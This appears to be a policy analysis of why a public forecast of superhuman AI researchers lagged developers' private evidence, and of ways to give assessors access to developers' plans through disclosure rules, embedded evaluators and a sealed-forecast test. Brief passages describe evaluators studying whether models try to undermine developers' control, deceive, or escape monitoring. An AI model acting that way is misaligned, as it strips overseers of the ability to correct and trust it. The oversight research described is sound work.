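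In August, Kokotajlo's forecast was the most aggressive in the group. His version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. METR's estimate was five months ahead of even the group's *AI 2027* scenario.

The group's revision of 10 November concerns when AI will reach what it calls the "superhuman AI researcher" level, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had given even odds that this would happen before 2029, and his co-authors had expected it later. All of them now think it will likely happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development a lot. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Lifland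 and colleagues write that METR's report was the largest of many influences on the revision.

They compared several ways of getting a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how much research and development work AI does | Late 2027 |
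| Extend the growing boost to research from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, in which AI improves itself without needing more chips | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Run the August model, but keep only the runs in which AI's factor is 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods agree better than one might expect, though partly because several of them use figures that Anthropic supplied. Most don't allow for AI speeding up research further, which would make their dates too late. But staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, in which case the real dates would be later than forecast.

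The February 2027 date stands out, but there is reason to trust it less. Even in the most aggressive August forecast, fewer than 4% of runs reached a factor of 1.7 by November, and this method keeps only those few runs, which have unusual assumptions. When the group also required AI's factor to have been 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the runs that reach 1.7.

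By a rough calculation, the new pace alone could explain most of the change. From 10 November 2026 to the end of 2028 is nearly 26 months. At twice the earlier pace, the same progress would take 13 months and end in December 2027. At METR's low figure of 1.3 times the earlier pace, it would end in July 2028, and at the high figure of 3 times, in July 2027. This overstates the effect somewhat, because Kokotajlo had already assumed in his August forecast that AI would speed up research.

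The group's dates have moved later and then earlier again. *AI 2027*, which was a scenario and not quite a forecast, described an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, taking place in 2027. By August 2026, even the group's most bullish member put the midpoint of his forecast more than a year later than that. The title of the November post says the explosion will happen "in 2027 After All". The group doesn't seem to always err in the same direction, although its largest recent surprise was that progress was faster than it expected.

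Its members can't yet say with any confidence why their model failed. They tried changing its structure and inputs, and call the results highly preliminary. One of their leading explanations concerns AI that has nearly taken over coding. They have also concluded that recent gains on the capability index must have sped up research more per point than earlier gains did. If so, the latest benchmark scores would not have been enough to correct the August forecast. The forecasters would also have needed to know how the latest models were changing work inside a company, which outsiders can't measure for themselves.

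### How far behind the public forecast was

The sequence from Anthropic's private estimate to the new public forecast took nearly four months:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before the new forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | End of the period covered by Anthropic's risk report, whose private version put the speed-up just below 2 | 118 |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes its public version: "not yet by a factor of 2" | 88 |
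| Mid-August | Kokotajlo's forecast: less than 4% for a factor of 1.7 in November | About 86 |
| 6 September | OpenAI publishes its figures on agent use | 65 |
| 12 September | Amodei writes that progress has become drastically faster | 59 |
| Late September | Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5 gives a speed-up of at least 1.5 | About 43 |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment | 5 |
| 10 November | The AI Futures Project publishes its new forecast | 0 |

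The date of Amodei's essay comes from *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), and the late September entry comes from Mowshowitz.

The first and third rows make the most telling comparison. When Kokotajlo's model put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up in November below one in 25, Anthropic's private central estimate for the summer was already above 1.7. Anthropic may not have defined a speed-up in exactly the same way. METR, for example, calculated its figure of 1.97 from only one of Anthropic's indicators. But in its companion review, METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. If Kokotajlo had seen the private version in August, he would surely have given 1.7 a higher probability.

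The forecasters took only five days to respond to METR, so almost all of the delay came before publication, unlike the delay in an annual assessment. For about the first 75 days, the public had no figure above 1 for the speed-up, only the statement that it was below 2. For the remaining 43 days it had a figure from Anthropic, but the AI Futures Project didn't publish a new forecast until an outside organisation had examined the company's data.

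The information lead was 3.7 months, measured from the private estimate to METR's report. This is more than Shlegeris's 2.5 months but within Kokotajlo's three to nine. Evidence less than four months old moved the expected date of a superhuman AI researcher by at least 12 months because it concerned the pace of progress.

The lag is longer if it is measured from an earlier date. If "roughly this summer" means June, Amodei or his staff may have noticed the change about five months before the forecast caught up. METR's analysis puts the start of the faster pace in October 2025, 13 months before the forecast caught up. But nobody inside or outside the AI developers could have recognised it then, because a new trend is visible only after several models. Anthropic later told investors that it had failed to notice large speed-ups promptly.

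### Was it really private evidence that outsiders lacked?

Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and that people with inside information "were already shouting from the rooftops". He made only minor changes to his forecasts after METR's report because he had already made the major ones. He thought forecasters who made large changes in November were probably right to do so, but had made a mistake earlier.

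Todd has a good case for the last six weeks, because the evidence was public. By late September Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 for the rise in pace, and a later document on one of its smaller models had put it at about 1.7, before METR's latest data raised it to 1.9. Todd also showed that outsiders could have reached similar dates from Anthropic's published chart of automated work. If the trend in that chart continued, Claude would be leading the company's research by the middle of 2027.

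His argument is weaker for August. The public risk report stated that the speed-up was less than 2, but not that it was close to 2. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), which appeared on the same day, described "early signs" of acceleration. The other numbers available were the eightfold rise in code, which Anthropic itself called an overstatement, and staff surveys that Redwood Research had good reasons to doubt. Forecasters could reasonably discount these. They would have needed to know which of the company's numbers to take seriously, and METR's report largely provided that information.

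The case supports the claim that public forecasts lag behind what developers privately know, but part of the lag came from distrust of the companies' numbers rather than secrecy. More disclosure by the companies would not have removed that part, because an outsider had to check the numbers first, which took 11 weeks.

The August forecast may also have been less far behind than it now seems. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, and the pace looks slower when other companies' models are included. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If the first explanation is right, Anthropic's later progress looks faster than it was. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would have the same effect. An outsider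 who followed the whole field and expected a modest speed-up might therefore have been roughly right about the field and wrong only about Anthropic.

In a follow-up on 18 November, OpenAI added a capability index for its own models to its measures of agent use and research activity. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents now completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of the checks that researchers make on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agent computing a day. Agents this uneven can still speed up research a great deal, but the AI Futures Project's dates assume that AI will soon do all of a research team's work as well as the best humans. The tasks at which agents fail could delay the rest.

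Private evidence changed well-informed people's minds, but it is too early to tell whether their new forecast is better than the old one. The predicted dates are close enough that 2027 should largely settle the question, unless companies slow down on purpose, as Anthropic has begun to do.

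## Ways to give assessors access to developers' plans and forecasts

Anthropic voluntarily let METR see its internal data. A US order briefly required developers to report planned training runs, but it ended in January 2025. The main remaining rules that cover models not yet built are European. Developers report to officials in Brussels, and the scientists who write international assessments don't see what they submit. Evaluators now also work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, though mostly to study safety rather than the pace of progress.

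### What governments ask for

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require companies to report "any ongoing or planned activities" to train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule under which companies would report each quarter on any such training run they planned within the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The reports would have shown US officials when a run was coming and roughly how big it was, but neither the order nor the proposed rule required companies to say what they expected the model to be able to do.

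Of the rules now in force, the EU's AI Act comes closest to giving assessors this access. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's test for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the test if its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the preamble, companies can know before training ends that a model will exceed this threshold, because they plan their computing power in advance. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission asks them to estimate the total training compute before the main pretraining run begins. Anthropic may therefore have already notified the Commission about the model it will start training in January, if it plans to sell that model in Europe.

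A forecaster learns little from the notification, though, because nearly every frontier training run now exceeds the threshold. GPT-4 probably did in 2022, and a run using a typical share of a gigawatt site would exceed it by a factor of about 80. The Act also applies to models that companies place on the market, so a company may not have to give notice of a model it keeps entirely for its own research.

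The EU's Code of Practice goes further and requires a forecast from its signatories. The Code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Each signatory divides the most serious risks into tiers and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. The full document goes to the Commission's AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary. Each company defines its own tiers, so nobody can average or compare the dates. The Code also doesn't require anyone to check later whether the forecasts were right.

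California's SB 53 covers models that developers use internally, which the European rules may miss. Large developers must summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use for the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another schedule they propose. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests. They concern risk, so a company could comply without disclosing how fast its models were improving. Buck Shlegeris mentions the law as a weak version of the radical transparency that Kokotajlo wants.

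In June 2026 another executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework works as a licensing system in practice. The framework concerns finished models. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Early access is of some use to government testers, but it doesn't help an international panel that can't find out what the testers saw.

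### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators look at the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

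Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that Anthropic cannot veto publication.

The assessment of Anthropic's pace, published three weeks later, was an early test of such terms. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether the findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they had removed. METR had seen forecasts of a future model's results, which gave it more access to forecasts than any government programme described above. Readers could learn from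 the published assessment how fast Anthropic was improving, but it didn't include what Anthropic expected next.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions in METR's report. The company's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), and declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. If a committee of MPs can't get this evidence, the *International AI Safety Report*, which has no legal powers, is unlikely to.

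OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their subjects are alignment, safeguards and monitoring:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly what limited the work as essential.
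- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using the run's records and unfinished versions of the model.
- Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.

The terms of Transluce's pilot at OpenAI are tighter than METR's at Anthropic. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on each request for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce will test at least one model that exists only inside the company, but it can't publish results about such models. The complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.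 However, Transluce can publish which requests it made and which ones OpenAI refused, and it takes no payment.

Under one of its terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the announcement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This would matter a great deal to anyone trying to report a forecast. An evaluator can often establish independently that a monitor failed, but when a researcher describes what they expect from next summer's model, there may be nothing to check until then except planning documents.

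Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists but thinks it falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers agreed. For forecasting, what the teams study matters more than how much access they have. None of the four teams is assigned to find out how fast OpenAI is progressing or what it plans to train, so they could all do excellent work without changing the public forecasts.

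| Arrangement | Planned runs or forecasts? | Who receives it | When | Can an international assessor see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Planned runs | Commerce Department | Each quarter, under the proposed rule | No |
| EU AI Act | Runs that will pass 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Within two weeks of knowing | Only a public list of models |
| EU Code of Practice | Dates for reaching the next risk tier | AI Office | When the company adopts or updates its framework | At most a summary |
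| California's SB 53 | Neither | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, as a rule | No |
| US framework of June 2026 | Neither | US government | Up to 30 days before release | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Some forecasts, in practice | METR's team | Continuing | The redacted report |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Neither is a stated subject | The assessors; in Transluce's case also a board committee | Six weeks to four months for the pilots with published lengths | Published reports only |

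### What the companies propose

The law that Amodei outlined at the end of November would rest on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The first is the most relevant here, as it would require companies to complete a risk assessment each time they "commence training or internal deployment" of a new frontier model. Lifland (2026), who quotes this requirement in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports it along with compulsory testing and embedded evaluators.

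Assessing a model's risks at the start of training requires a forecast, even if only an implicit one, of what the model will be able to do. To help assessors, legislators would only need to add a requirement that the company write this forecast down in numbers and show it to the evaluators.

Amodei's speed limit would also give assessors more time, because a much more capable model would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help to improve its successors. A study as long as METR's at Anthropic, which took 77 days, would just about fit in that period. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which is too short for such a study and half the time METR once needed just to review a company document. Lifland expects the 60-to-90-day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and would prefer an even longer one.

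In June, Anthropic had already proposed a legal framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that would require regular public risk reports in addition to what California and New York already demand. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the reports would appear at least every six months, and a rating and assignment system would stop companies from seeking out a lenient evaluator. Six months is a long time by the standards of 2026. If each report also took 30 days to publish, as Anthropic's did in August, something the company learned the day after a report's cut-off date would stay private for about seven months.

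OpenAI wants a legal duty to report progress towards self-improving AI. Even without one, it plans to keep publishing figures on this progress as far as security and proprietary information allow. Its policy blueprint would have a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measure the progress. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI presents its requirements as a list, although they have to come in a certain order and depend on conditions it doesn't mention. The objection seems right for this requirement at least, since OpenAI calls its own measurements preliminary and somebody has to decide what to measure before a government can require it. Tracking progress would still address the main cause of the lag in autumn 2026, which was that outsiders didn't know the pace had changed.

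The most direct proposal is for developers to publish their forecasts. Twice a year, for example, each developer could give the score, with a range, that it expects its best internal model to have on a shared capability index in six and twelve months. An annual assessment could then print these forecasts next to the public trend line for comparison.

### Objections to showing outsiders the plans

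Anthropic refused the committee on the grounds that the redacted information could speed up other developers. That is a serious objection to publishing methods but a weaker one to publishing forecasts, because an expected score doesn't reveal how the company hopes to reach it. OpenAI has also shown that a company can publish a lot about training without disclosing absolute quantities. In September it reported that the chips allocated to its Astra-class reinforcement learning had fallen by a further 59.2% in a week in August, after new security restrictions, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. Mowshowitz adds that it later released data on how its models' perplexity, another way of expressing loss, changed over time.

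Still, a forecast of an unusually big jump would alert competitors that there was something to look for. Delaying publication would avoid this, but the forecast would come too late to be useful. In the autumn the information lead was 3.7 months, so outsiders would have caught up before a forecast delayed by six months came out. It seems better to show the forecast immediately to a few people who can keep it confidential.

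Each additional person who reads a developer's plans and forecasts makes it easier for a rival company or a state to steal them. Evaluators who work on company premises with company equipment add the least risk, while an international panel with members from dozens of governments adds the most. No security arrangement is likely to reassure a developer about sharing these documents with such a panel. The panel might have to rely on a one-sentence statement from an evaluator, for instance that the developers it has visited expect faster progress than the public trend implies. The panel couldn't verify the statement, but it could ask several evaluators whether they agreed.

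Companies that share confidential plans with rivals can break antitrust rules even if they never discuss prices, and Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Reporting to a regulator or an independent evaluator is much safer. Sharing only averages can still be risky. If an average covers three companies, any two could pool their figures and work out the third's. American regulators used to regard industry surveys as generally safe if a third party ran them, the data were over three months old, and at least five companies took part with none too dominant, but they withdrew that guidance in 2023.

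Liability is another obstacle. Anthropic now has shareholders who might sue over a forecast that turned out wrong. OpenAI would be more exposed if it published forecasts while preparing to go public, because the legal protection for companies' forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings. Giving forecasts as ranges with stated probabilities would help, and legislators could specify that an incorrect forecast made in good faith isn't evidence of deception.

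Forecasts of danger raise a harder problem because they create legal risk. If a company predicts that its next model could help with cyberattacks and the model later does, the prediction becomes evidence that the company knew, so its lawyers would rather it predicted nothing. Companies would therefore probably understate the danger unless someone could check their forecasts against internal documents. A law could keep such forecasts out of court, but that would take evidence away from people the model had harmed. It would also be hard to reconcile with Amodei's view, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that complying with AI law shouldn't shield companies from liability.

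The last worry is that disclosure would make the race between developers worse. A company that learns of a rival's big model due in spring might cut its own testing short. Kokotajlo has stopped worrying about this because he thinks rivals already race about as hard as they can. That is no longer obvious, since Anthropic has just postponed a training run, and a company that is holding back could speed up if a rival's plans alarmed it. Disclosure could also make it easier to hold back. Anthropic could more easily extend its delay if it could confirm that nobody else was about to start a larger run, and Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the step that makes promises about pace verifiable. It is unclear which effect would be stronger. Keeping individual forecasts from competitors avoids most of the risk but also gives up some of the reassurance.

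### A test with sealed forecasts

All these arrangements assume that developers' forecasts are worth seeing, which the sceptics doubt. The policy chief of Hugging Face, Irene Solaiman, has said that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Forecasting lends itself to a repeatable test, which could run as follows:

1. The developer and an independent assessor choose what to forecast. It might be the new model's score on a capability index, its time horizon at 80% success, and its score on tasks that the assessor keeps secret. They also fix how much computing power the model will have used when the assessor tests it.
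2. Before training starts, the developer writes down a median and an 80% range for each quantity. It keeps the document but publishes a hash, a short code computed from the text that would come out differently if anyone changed a character. The document includes a long random number, because otherwise outsiders could guess likely forecasts and check each guess against the code.
3. On the same day, a panel of outsiders forecasts the same quantities from public information. Evaluators inside the company make their own forecasts too, which helps to separate the value of the evidence from the skill of the people using it.
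4. The assessor tests the model at the agreed point. The developer opens its document when it releases the model, or after 12 months if it hasn't.

For an 80% range from *L* to *U*, a standard scoring rule gives each forecaster this penalty:

penalty = (*U* − *L*) + 10 × (distance of the result outside the range)

Forecasters lose points for a wide range even when it is right, and far more for a narrow range that is wrong, so they get the lowest penalty on average by stating the range they really believe.

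Here is how three runs might turn out. Every number in the table is invented.

| Run | Outsiders' median and range | Developer's median and range | Result | Outsiders' penalty | Developer's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 188 (182–194) | 194 (190–199) | 193 | 12 | 9 |
| B | 197 (190–204) | 204 (200–208) | 198 | 14 | 28 |
| C | 203 (196–210) | 212 (208–216) | 213 | 44 | 8 |
| Total | | | | 70 | 45 |

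The developer's forecasts are more accurate overall, although it expected far too much of run B. The assessor checks whether outsiders lag by looking at the direction of their errors. The outsiders' medians are too low by 5, 1 and 10 points, or 5.3 on average, which is a lag of 4.6 months at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured. The developer's medians are too high by 2 points on average, so it expects results 1.7 months too early.

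If Kokotajlo is right, real data should show the outsiders' shortfall growing from year to year while the developers' doesn't. If Shlegeris is about right and his estimate carries over to capability scores, developers' medians should be closer to the result than outsiders' by about 3 points, or 2.5 months of progress, compared with 2.7 points in the invented example. The sceptics would expect either no consistent difference or developers who are consistently too optimistic.

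Three runs would prove very little. If the outsiders' errors kept the same average and spread, a standard 95% interval for their average error would not exclude zero until the sixth run. Even six may be too few, because everyone's forecasts for models trained in the same few months tend to be wrong in the same direction. Several companies would need to take part for a couple of years.

An evaluator allowed to read the sealed document could publish one statement straight away on whether the developer expects its next model to be above, on or below the public trend line. In the three invented runs, the answer would be "above" each time if the outsiders' medians followed that line. That answer would have misled assessors about run B but given them a valuable warning about run C.

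### How a developer could game the test

A developer could game the test in several ways. In run B, the model scored two points below the bottom of the forecast range. A few more weeks of reinforcement learning might have raised its score to 200 and cut the penalty from 28 to 8, so the test has to fix the amount of computing power in advance. The developer could also cancel the release and hope that run B was forgotten, which would leave it with 17 penalty points over two runs, against 56 for the outsiders. To prevent this, the sealed document has to be opened after 12 months whatever happens, and the assessor has to be able to test an unreleased model.

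A company can also publish hashes of ten different forecasts and later reveal only the most accurate one. A public register with one entry per training run would prevent this, as long as someone inside the company can confirm that every run is registered.

The scoring rule encourages honesty only in developers that want a good score. Suppose a developer fears that a good score would lead to compulsory disclosure. Before run C, its staff expect 212, but it submits the outsiders' likely forecast of 203, with a range of 196 to 210. Its penalty for that run rises from 8 to 44, and its total from 45 to 81, which is worse than the outsiders' 70. The published conclusion would be that developers have no special knowledge of their next models.

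The best defence against misleading forecasts is probably to use the ones a company has already made for itself. Before it commits a billion dollars to a training run, someone has to tell its executives what they will get for the money. An embedded evaluator could take the numbers from that planning document and seal them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around verifying or refuting developers' claims about safety, and a forecast that executives have relied on could be checked in the same way. A company could still show evaluators a second, misleading set of planning documents, but it would have to hide the real ones from people who talk to its staff every day. Under Anthropic's proposed framework, it would also risk civil penalties for false statements and exposure by legally protected whistleblowers.
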